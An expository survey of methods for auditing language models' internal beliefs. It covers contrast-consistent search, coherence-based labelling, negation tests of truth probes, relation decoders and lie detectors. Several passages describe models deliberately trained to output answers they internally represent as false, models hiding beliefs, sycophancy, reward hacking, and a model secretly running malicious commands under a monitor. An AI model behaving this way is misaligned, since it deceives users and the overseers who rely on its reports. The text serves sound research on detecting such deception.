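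### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

Researchers can train a model to encode the truth but output something else, and then study it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) took eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and trained a separate copy of each on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. These models are truthful when the prompt mentions Alice and systematically wrong when it mentions Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78. EleutherAI tested VINC-S on models of this kind.

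The main test again fitted probes on Alice's easy questions, which an auditor can often verify, and scored how well they ranked true statements above false ones on Bob's hard questions. Averaged over datasets, a probe trained to follow Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. Mallen and colleagues report how much of this gap each method recovers:

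share recovered = (score − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53)

| Method | Fitted on | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised probe on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |
| PCA | All questions | 36% |

The supervised result is encouraging because the activations still contained much of the right answer where the model had been trained to output a wrong one. On questions no harder than those used for fitting, the share rose to 89%.

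The results for the unsupervised methods are less useful to an auditor. CCS and PCA recovered about half of the gap when Mallen and colleagues restricted them to questions where the model could be trusted, but an auditor would have to know which questions those are. An auditor without labels would want to fit CCS on all the questions, and when Mallen and colleagues did this, it recovered only 15% of the gap. In every case, they also used correct answers to decide which end of the probe meant "true".

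CCS and PCA rarely switched to Bob's answers, which counts against the worry about other people's beliefs. When their probes did well on the questions they were fitted on, they nearly always did well on Bob's questions too. Supervised probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. However, the model learned Bob's errors from brief extra training on one narrow rule. Models are trained on far more text about real people, so they may represent those people's beliefs much more prominently.

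Prompt wording mattered again. On Mistral-7B, CCS fitted on Alice's easy questions recovered 67% of the gap with a single prompt template and none of it with a mixture of ten or more. When every template in the mixture ended with the question "Is the statement factually correct?", it recovered 52%. The shared question probably makes truth stand out more from the differences in style.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model's answer is untrustworthy without working out the right answer. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new question's pattern lay from the usual range. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a score of up to 0.95 using supervised probes and up to 0.90 using CCS probes, where 0.5 is guessing. The detector needs trusted examples to define what is normal, but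 no examples of failure. An unusual pattern doesn't prove an error, so someone still has to investigate each flagged question.

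## Labels chosen for mutual coherence

The CCS loss compares only the two completions of a single question, so a probe can satisfy it while marking both "kangaroos are mammals" and "kangaroos are fish" as true. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposed internal coherence maximization (ICM), which compares answers across a whole dataset. A language model labels every example true or false, and a search looks for labels where each is easy to predict from the others and no two break a simple logical rule. An auditor could then flag the examples where these labels differ from a deployed model's answers.

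ICM uses a pretrained model, one that has learned to predict text but has not been further trained as an assistant. It works from the model's output probabilities and doesn't need activations.

### The score and the search

For a set D of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the score is

U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j)

P is the probability that the model assigns to an example's label when the prompt contains all the other examples and their labels. c(i, j) is 1 if the labels of examples i and j contradict each other and 0 otherwise. For instance, it is 1 if "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" are both labelled true. The weight α is normally 50.

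Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the search builds one up step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent combination for the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

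With α at 50, adding a label with a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by about 5.3, unless it also makes other labels easier to predict. The search would accept that drop 59% of the time on its first step but less than 2% on its thousandth. It can also return to an example and change its label, which limits the effect of bad initial labels. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong on one dataset, accuracy fell only moderately.

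They illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do statements 3 and 4. The probabilities in this table are invented, and every label in a row has the same probability. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice.

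| Labels for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability of each label | 50 × sum of logs | Penalty | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, true, false, true | 0.9 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.6 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.4 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| All true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The top two rows are exact opposites, so CCS would give both the same loss. ICM can separate them because the model has learned what "harmless" means, and honesty and correct code fit the word better.

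Labelling everything true gets the best score here, because a penalty of 4 is small compared with a weight of 50. Wen and colleagues also found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search repairs each one directly. Without the rule against contradictions, the search almost always ended with the same label everywhere when the model compared chatbot replies, but the results were only moderately worse on questions about common misconceptions.

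### Results against true labels and human labels

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on ICM's labels, then measured their accuracy on new questions from four tasks. In GSM8K, the model judges solutions to school maths problems. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers that may repeat a misconception. In Alpaca, it decides which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless. In the fourth task, it guesses which of two blog posts a man wrote.

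| Accuracy (%) | True labels | Human labels | ICM labels | CCS probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 78.1 | – | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | – | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | – | 79.7 | – |

In the blog task, five people read pairs of posts and picked the one in each pair they thought a man had written. Their labels were perfectly consistent, as expected when people choose one post from each pair, but they were right on only 60% of the test pairs and 53.8% of the training pairs. Checking the labels for contradictions would not have revealed these errors. ICM reached about 80% accuracy under the same one-post-per-pair rule, so its advantage came from what the model had learned about men's and women's writing.

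On Alpaca, the answer counted as correct is the majority view of four annotators, while each human training label comes from one annotator. ICM's lead there means it predicted the majority view better than labels from single annotators did.

The method also worked at a larger scale. Wen and colleagues used a faster variant to train a reward model, which scores replies during further training, and then used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

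They also built a task on which the method had to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun and made pairs of poems in which only one mentions it. The instructions asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. Preferring the sun poem gives a coherent set of labels, but so do many other preferences, and nothing in the task pointed the model to that one. An auditor whose standard is unusual, or just rare in the training text, would have the same problem.

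*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability (the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on). ICM maximises a close variant. The paper's guarantee on accuracy is best when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that produced the true answers. The supervision therefore comes from the pretraining text, and where that text repeats a misconception, the misconception may well be the coherent answer. The proof also assumes some true labels, and the paper offers only a conjecture for the case with none.

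### How much coherence contributed

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM mattered. They compared a model with no examples in its prompt to one with many correctly labelled examples, and measured how much of the gap simpler methods closed. Putting a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt closed 53 to 93% of it, depending on the dataset. Even with random labels, examples show the model what the task looks like. Using the model's own predictions as examples and enforcing the logical rules closed 83 to 100%. Much of ICM's apparent success at finding the truth may therefore have come from conveying the task.

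They also found that true labels leaked into the TruthfulQA result. The consistency rule required answers to a question to get the same label whenever their true labels matched, so the experimenters needed the answer key to apply it. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government, and the candidate answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule requires the model to accept all four or reject all four, so a model that knows London is a capital correctly rejects the other three without knowing anything about them. Because ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA relied on true labels, an auditor should give it little weight.

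Shrivastava and colleagues had difficulty rerunning ICM. With the published code and the original settings, the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. An auditor without labels couldn't have known when to stop. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

Later projects did get good results from ICM. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used it to predict how various groups of people answer survey questions. (Feng also worked on the original ICM paper.) With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM's labels gave 71.7% accuracy on opinions by country and 81.9% on opinions by US party affiliation, against 71.2% and 81.0% for true labels. They then scrambled some of ICM's labels to make a set that was equally accurate but less coherent, and prediction accuracy dropped by roughly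 eight points on both surveys. The accuracy of individual labels therefore doesn't explain all of ICM's benefit, and coherence also helped. But these experiments tested how well a set of examples steers a model, while an auditor needs to know whether each label is right.

A test on human rights shows how the choice of test can make a method look better than it is. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested models on 8,094 statements such as "women have the right to equal pay". The statements come from the earlier Delphi experiment, which combined 38 rights with 213 social identities. Alizadeh and colleagues counted a failure whenever a model did not affirm the right. ICM failed on 4.1% of the statements, against 9.85% for chat models and 11.97% for pretrained ones. But the expected answer is always "true", so the degenerate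 solution of giving every example the same label could score perfectly. Some failures may also not be errors, because a model that rejects "women have the right to equal pay" could be describing the law in some countries. All the models failed less often when the statements said "should have the right".

### Features more salient than truth

Most of the datasets so far were easier to work with than the data in a real audit would be. They had roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, every example had a definite answer, and no other feature stood out more than correctness. Canavan and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

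They tested unsupervised methods, including CCS and PCA, as well as "easy-to-hard" training, in which a probe learns from labelled examples of a much easier task. Their easy examples were statements that one number is larger than another. Instead of ICM, they used bootstrapped prompting, which takes less compute and feeds the model's predictions back as examples. Shrivastava and colleagues had found it to be about as accurate as ICM.

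They began with GSM8K problems that each had one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a distracting feature to one of the two at random. When the prompt reported that a professor agreed with one solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. With extra punctuation, most lost less than 5 points, and with a change of tense, less than 2. The professor is similar to Alice in the earlier experiments, and the loss of accuracy again seems to depend on how much the model attends to the distraction.

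Natural distractions did more harm than these artificial ones. The LIAR dataset contains political statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method's predictions still matched its political leaning better than its accuracy, so an audit for false political claims would have sorted the statements largely by party.

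The result was similar on Civil Comments, a set of reader comments from news sites. When the task was to find sexually explicit comments, every method except bootstrapped prompting identified toxic comments about as well as explicit ones, or better. The prompts in both tests named the intended property, so a clear instruction isn't enough to make a method find it.

### Rare failures and questions without answers

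Unbalanced data should be a particular problem for CCS, because it subtracts the group means of the "Yes" and "No" texts before training. If every solution in the training set is wrong, every "Yes" text is false and every "No" text is true, so the subtraction should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference in wording. In practice, CCS and PCA did at least as well on GSM8K when all the training solutions were wrong as when half were. They did much worse when all the solutions were correct, and nobody has explained the asymmetry.

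A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands. Most of the commands came from GPT-4o mini, which was either doing a normal task or secretly trying to download and run a harmful program. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one. Random guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. Easy-to-hard training doesn't use these sequences, so the imbalance can't affect it. It scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model.

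Even the higher score might not transfer to other data. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a probe could have gained some accuracy by detecting the weaker model's commands.

A detector's alarms are also less reliable when failures are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malicious sequences and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, which is roughly consistent with a score of 0.87. If half of the sequences are malicious, 80% of its alarms are correct. But if only 100 of 10,000 sequences are malicious, it raises 80 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones, so only about 4% are correct.

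For questions with no definite answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as the claim that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. A good method should give the maths solutions very high or very low truth scores and the opinions middling ones. To measure this, they used

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X),

where G is the set of scores on the maths and X is an equal mixture of the scores on maths and politics. If the maths scores are 2 or −2 and the political scores are 0.5 or −0.5, equally often, the result is 0.94. If the political scores are also 2 or −2, it is 0.5.

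Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6, although some scored above 0.8 at ranking the maths solutions. CCS mostly separated maths from politics. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that bootstrapped prompting went further wrong and ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels are highly coherent, but an auditor who trusted them would have flagged every conservative answer as an error.

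The researchers acknowledge that the mixture of school maths and politics is artificial. But they made the test easier in other ways, by using true labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true" and by picking the layer where CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K. An auditor without an answer key could do neither, and would probably get worse results on the same data.

### Remedies

Canavan and colleagues hoped that truth might be among the next most salient features if it wasn't the most salient, so they combined up to 256 probes, either random ones or the leading PCA directions. In one version, they reversed any probe that mostly disagreed with those already in the group. In another, they gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy labelled task. They also trained single probes on the CCS loss and the easy labels together.

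Ensembles of PCA probes avoided the confusion between accuracy and political leaning on LIAR, where all the other methods failed, but not the confusion with toxicity on Civil Comments. No combination worked reliably across the three conditions. Agreement among probes is also a doubtful guide, since probes that have picked up the same distraction will agree. The clustering method of Laurito and colleagues, which had helped against random words and Alice's opinion, made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA when the distraction was the professor.

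Research on training points to the same weakness. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), a model can learn well from its own majority votes even when many are wrong, because scattered errors push the training in different directions and cancel out in a large enough batch. Errors that push in the same direction don't cancel at any batch size. The paper gives widely held misconceptions as one example of where self-generated labels should fail. A label-free audit most needs to catch these errors, because the people checking the model are likely to share them.

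Training a model to be more coherent can strengthen a fault. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave open models one of several faults, then applied seven methods that reward agreement between a model's own outputs. The methods tended to reduce reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in how a task is scored. But they tended to increase sycophancy, here the habit of confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12 to 42% of runs. Africa and Mani suggest that pressure for consistency removes faults that appear intermittently and reinforces stable ones. The evidence that it reinforces stable faults is better, because much of the improvement on intermittent faults also appeared in models trained on their own outputs without selection for agreement.

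A small number of human labels may help more than a better coherence score. ICM's search shows which labels are hardest to predict from the rest, and Mahbub and colleagues had people answer the corresponding questions for groups that the training text covers poorly. These labels generalised better than the same number on arbitrary questions. An auditor who can collect only a few labels could choose examples the same way, but should also include some at random. A misconception that fits well with everything else the model has learned will be easy to predict, so a search for uncertain labels would miss it.

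## Truth probes and relation decoders tested under negation

An auditor who can label some simple facts can train a truth probe on them and then apply it to unlabelled statements. If the probe classifies both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, either the model is incoherent or the probe is measuring something other than truth. The auditor can't tell which from the contradiction alone.

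### Training sets without "not"

A supervised truth probe is a classifier that learns from the activations of statements labelled true or false. The usual version takes the activation vector h at the end of a statement, subtracts the mean μ of the training statements, and computes

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)).

Training chooses the vector w that best separates true statements from false ones. Researchers call w a truth direction.

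In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested an early type of truth probe. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained these probes on statements without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". The probes' accuracy fell to around 50% on negated sentences, even after some training on other negated sentences. The tests used LLaMA 30b, according to Levinstein and Herrmann's post *still no lie detector for llms*.

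Herrmann and Levinstein later explained why high accuracy had been misleading. A training set has to consist of settled facts, and on settled facts many properties, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists, coincide with truth. If no sentence in the set contains "not", a strong association between words such as "Paris" and "France" also coincides with truth.

An accuracy near 50% is also ambiguous, because the probe may be guessing, or it may be right about ordinary statements and systematically wrong about negated ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, could distinguish these cases because they trained a probe at every layer and scored the negated statements separately.

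### Inverted readings in layers 4 to 10

Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They trained the probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and then applied them to statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The score is again the chance that a probe ranks a true statement above a false one, so a score of 0 means that it ranks every false statement above every true one.

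From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on the ordinary statements. On the negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 because they classified true statements as false and false ones as true. This inversion disappeared in the middle layers, where probes trained only on ordinary statements worked well on both kinds.

A score of 0 requires as much information as a score of 1. The pattern of errors suggests what that information is:

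| Statement | Do city and country match? | Actually true? | Reading in layers 4–10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | True |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No | False |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | No | True |
| Paris is not in Australia | No | Yes | False |

The readings track whether the city is in the country. A natural interpretation is that the model has retrieved this fact in these layers but has not yet combined it with the "not".

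Poulis and colleagues measured the change using two directions. One separates true from false statements but reverses when they are negated, and the other separates them regardless of negation. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more than the reversing one. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues had studied only layer 12 and concluded that models represent truth in a plane spanned by both directions. The newer results suggest that layer 12 is midway through a computation.

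An auditor who probed layer 7 would find a contradiction in almost every pair of a statement and its negation. A few layers later, the same model shows hardly any on the same statements, so the contradictions result from the auditor's choice of layer. But if the auditor chooses a layer because its readings satisfy the negation rule, then, as with contrast-consistent search, satisfying that rule is not evidence that the model is consistent. The auditor would have to test the layer on a different rule.

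Adding negated statements to the training set also helps. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a truth direction learned from statements about cities, Spanish–English translations, and the negations of both. It separated true from false perfectly among ordinary statements and among negated ones. On 200 other statements, its median score across 15 models was 0.96. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, its median true-positive rate was 0.50, so a probe with a high score may still fail to catch most cases when false alarms have to be rare.

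### Conjunctions, counts and sums

At layer 25, the probes trained on single facts also worked on pairs of facts joined by "and". They did much worse on statements about counts, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund."

Training on shorter lists, where the count is simpler, didn't solve the problem. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The difficulty begins at three cities, because with two the model can check whether both are in the named country, which is no harder than judging two facts joined by "and".

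Probes were similarly limited on arithmetic. The truth of an equation such as "37 + 15 = 52" became readable in later layers than the truth of a simple fact. Probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

The gap between 0.57 and 0.82 arose because the first probe missed information that the activations held. The remaining gap, between 0.82 and 1, is harder to explain, because the model may have miscounted or may store the result in a form that a linear probe at the last token can't read. Comparing the probes with the model's own answers would have helped to decide between these explanations, but Poulis and colleagues did not do so. The harder statements are also longer, and the largest of the four models they tested has nine billion parameters, so the limit may be different in larger models.

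### Changing the prompt changes the direction

Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For single, negated and joined facts, the truth direction learned with this prompt was almost at right angles to the one learned without it. In some layers, probes trained on bare statements were much less accurate when the question was added. Differently worded questions gave similar directions. Replacing the question with the nonsense phrase "Green table running bright." also shifted the direction, but less, so the mere presence of extra words explains only part of the effect.

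*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured this dependence for a different concept, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Each direction is the mean activation on prompts that announce a test minus the mean on prompts that suggest ordinary use. With the wording fixed, directions computed from two separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. With different wordings around the same tasks, the similarity fell to 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

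The wording even determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware of being tested. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the correlation between size and score was 0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another. Noël estimated that using more wordings would make such comparisons much more reliable, and that testing on more items would hardly help.

Noël did not test truth probes, but other researchers build truth directions with the same subtraction. An auditor should therefore repeat a reading with several prompts before attributing a contradiction to the model, just as tests of outputs need several phrasings of each question.

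### Models that mishandle "not"

Some contradictions come from the model itself. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found them without a probe, by giving eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The negated question is odd, but "Madrid" is clearly a wrong answer to it. When a model answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

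The models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how the models process the word "not", which weakens the components that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens others that favour another city, such as Paris. If support for "Madrid" is strong, the weakening isn't enough to change the answer.

A model can also represent the truth of a negated statement and still answer wrongly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six pretrained base models with versions their developers had trained further as assistants. Probes decoded the truth of negated geographical statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models gave answers that did not reflect it until they were trained further.

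To find where the repair took place, Laubrock moved activations between the two versions of a model. From about halfway through the network, the repair came from activations at the words after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement also contributed, strongly in one of the four models examined. The base models' errors were real, but they arose largely when the models turned information into an answer.

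*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters on whether statements followed from some premises. The model answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although half of the correct answers were "no". A supervised probe on its activations was right 89.8% of the time and distinguished valid statements from negated ones almost perfectly. An auditor who saw only the outputs would conclude that the model accepts both a claim and its negation, even though its activations separate the two.

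### Relation decoders

A truth probe classifies a whole statement. A relation decoder takes a subject, such as France, and predicts the object that the model associates with it under a given relation, such as Paris for "capital". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* that a single linear map can often do this.

Let s be the activation vector for the subject in a middle layer, and o the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the next word. The model computes o from s through many nonlinear steps. The decoder approximates them all with

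o ≈ βWs + b.

The matrix W describes how much each number in o changes when a number in s changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues calculated W from the model itself for eight examples of a relation and averaged the results. They calculated the offset b from the same examples. W underestimated the size of the changes, so they multiplied it by a constant β greater than 1.

Negation can't expose a bad relation decoder the way it exposes a bad truth probe. If the decoder returns "Paris", the auditor infers that "the capital of France is Paris" is true and that its negation is false, so the two verdicts are consistent whatever the decoder returns. Hernandez and colleagues instead checked how often the decoder's answer matched the model's own answer for new subjects, comparing only the first token.

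"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested linear decoders on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. For 48% of the relations, the decoder matched the model's output for a majority of subjects. It failed badly on others, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive. No linear method matched GPT-J on more than 6% of companies there, even though GPT-J correctly named the heads of 69 companies.

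They also ran the map in reverse to test whether the model uses the information. To change the answer from o to o′, they added W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the subject's activations, using an approximate inverse of W. Such an edit could make the model predict that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. For almost every relation, the edits succeeded more often than the decoder matched the model's answers.

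Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a similar spread on OLMo-3-7B. The decoder for capitals agreed with the model in 87.5% of cases, but the decoder for people's fathers agreed in only 7.5%. An auditor who trusted the father decoder would conclude that, for nearly everyone, the model states one father and represents another, when in fact the decoder doesn't work for that relation.

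To explain why some relations decode better than others, Rohweder and colleagues used the prompt "{} is known for", filled in with a name, to build a linear readout that contained no information about any particular relation. Across 28 relations, the higher this readout ranked the model's eventual answer, the better the relation's own decoder tended to work (correlation 0.74). Decoding therefore seems to work best when the answer is among the things the model already associates with the subject's name.

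High agreement can also mislead. When asked where people had studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people. A decoder can match that first token without identifying the university.

### Stating Oslo and representing London

Hernandez and colleagues used their decoders to build an "attribute lens", which shows what a decoder reads from the activations at each layer. They tested whether it could recover facts that GPT-J knew but had been led to misstate. Some prompts stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked the model to complete the sentence again. Others stated the falsehood once and added the instruction "Repeat exactly". There were 11,891 prompts of each type.

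| Prompt | Model's first choice correct | Lens's first choice correct | Correct answer in lens's top three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falsehood repeated | 2% | 54% | 71% |
| "Repeat exactly" | 3% | 63% | 78% |

The lens often recovered "London" from the activations at the word "England" while the model was about to output "Oslo". This is good evidence that the correct fact was still available inside the model, but weaker evidence that the model represented the sentence it was given as false. Also, if a model has been told to repeat a sentence, repeating it is not a mistake.

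As with contrast-consistent search, a disagreement between the decoder and the model's output is more informative when the outputs are unreliable, and in this test they were almost always wrong. Suppose instead that a model answers 950 of 1,000 ordinary questions correctly, and a decoder matches 60% of those correct answers. The decoder would disagree with the other 380. Even if it also disagreed with all 50 wrong answers, only about 12% of its disagreements would indicate a model error.

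### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein's standards help decide when a readable property should be called a belief. This table shows how they apply to the truth directions that Poulis and colleagues found.

| Standard | What it requires | Layers 4–10 | Around layer 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Correct readings where the model should have true beliefs | Nearly perfect on ordinary facts, reversed on negated ones | High on both |
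| Coherence | Consistent readings across rephrasings and logical combinations | Fails on negation | Holds for negation and "and" |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading truth in every subject area | Truth of sums not yet readable | Transfers from simple sums to facts, but fails on longer counts |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Not tested | Not tested |

The early direction would pass an accuracy test without negations, but it fails on coherence, so its contradictions are not contradictory beliefs in the model. The later direction is a much better candidate for representing what the model believes, at least about simple facts.

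Uniformity is the most debatable of the four standards. A model might track truth differently for different subjects, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it would then have beliefs in some sense. They include the standard because an auditor needs a method that still works where nobody knows the answers. They would also accept a method that reads different layers for different kinds of sentence, provided a theory specifies in advance which layer to use. The results on negation and counting could contribute to such a theory, since truth becomes readable in later layers when a statement takes more steps to evaluate.

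An experimenter can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and observing the output. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. Pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false should make the model less likely to recommend one. Without a test like this, a probe shows only that the information is present.

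### Whose belief it is

Passing tests on simple facts doesn't show whether a probe reads the model's own beliefs or those of a character the model is playing. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters, such as a conspiracy theorist, who reject well-known facts. Many of the eight probes tested failed to flag the false claims reliably, especially when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. A probe may also respond to how coherent or likely a statement sounds, as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns about its own truth probes.

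*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. The two detectors based on activations did much worse on these models than on models that had only been prompted to lie. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had used the same kind of reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

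Smolin and Wilder avoid having to choose a layer by inferring beliefs from behaviour. Their method doesn't need correct answers, and it can show that some apparent contradictions don't involve conflicting beliefs.

Suppose a bet wins two units if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking if the event's probability is above one third. A model that believes the probability is 0.4 should take the bet, and it should also act if told to do so whenever the probability exceeds one third. If it follows the instruction but refuses the bet, its decisions conflict. A single belief of 0.4 still explains both decisions if the model requires a higher probability, such as 0.5, before it will bet. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was framed as a bet. This difference had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

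For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other responses. An auditor of a capable model may therefore learn more by asking it directly than by using an untested probe, unless there is reason to think the model is concealing something.

Their method also gives a way to study whether a belief belongs to the model or to a role it is playing. Beliefs inferred from one piece of reasoning usually predicted decisions made after that reasoning better than decisions made after another attempt at the same case. Their experiments compared only separate attempts at reasoning, but an auditor could compare characters in the same way. If a belief inferred from a model's ordinary answers also predicted its decisions while it played a conspiracy theorist, that would suggest the belief is the model's own.

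## Comparing a model's confusions with a human concept graph

Like Smolin and Wilder, Boggust and colleagues work from a model's behaviour instead of its activations. In their method, abstraction alignment, an auditor looks at how a model divides its probability among possible answers and checks whether a human concept graph groups those answers together. A model that has learned human categories should confuse an apple with other fruit more often than with a motorcycle.

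### From probabilities to a score

The graph runs from specific concepts at the bottom, such as "oak", to general ones at the top, such as "tree". For each image or sentence, the auditor takes three steps:

1. Match each of the model's possible outputs to a concept in the graph.
2. Give that concept the probability that the model assigns to the output.
3. Work upwards, adding to each concept the values of the concepts directly below it.

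"Tree" therefore gets the sum of the probabilities for oak, maple, willow, palm and pine. The auditor measures the uncertainty at each level by its entropy,

H = −Σ v ln v,

where v runs over the values of the concepts at that level. H is zero when one concept has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Abstraction match is the average drop in entropy from a lower level to a higher one, over N inputs:

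M = (1/N) Σᵢ [Hᵢ(lower level) − Hᵢ(higher level)]

Boggust and colleagues illustrate the idea with three photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups. The entropies below are calculated from the model's rounded probabilities and are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Model's probabilities | Entropy over classes | Entropy over groups | Share removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
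| Oak 0.61, willow 0.21, maple 0.18 | 0.94 | 0 | 100% |
| Shark 0.62, whale 0.20, dolphin 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 28% |
| Elephant 0.58, bear 0.23, mushroom 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0% |

The three sets of probabilities are almost the same, so an auditor who looked only at the model's confidence would treat the photographs alike. In the first, almost all the probability goes to trees, but it is divided among species. In the second, the model gives 0.62 to fish and 0.38 to aquatic mammals. In the third, the probability stays spread over three groups. The model may be very uncertain about that photograph, or it may have learned to associate elephants with mushrooms because both are grey.

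Merging classes can never increase entropy, so some drop is almost guaranteed. A model that had learned nothing and gave all 100 classes the same probability would go from 4.6 nats to 3.0, a drop of 35%. But a model that split its probability between two random classes would usually show no drop, since two random classes share a group only 4% of the time. An auditor therefore needs a baseline, such as the score the same probabilities get when the classes are shuffled among the groups.

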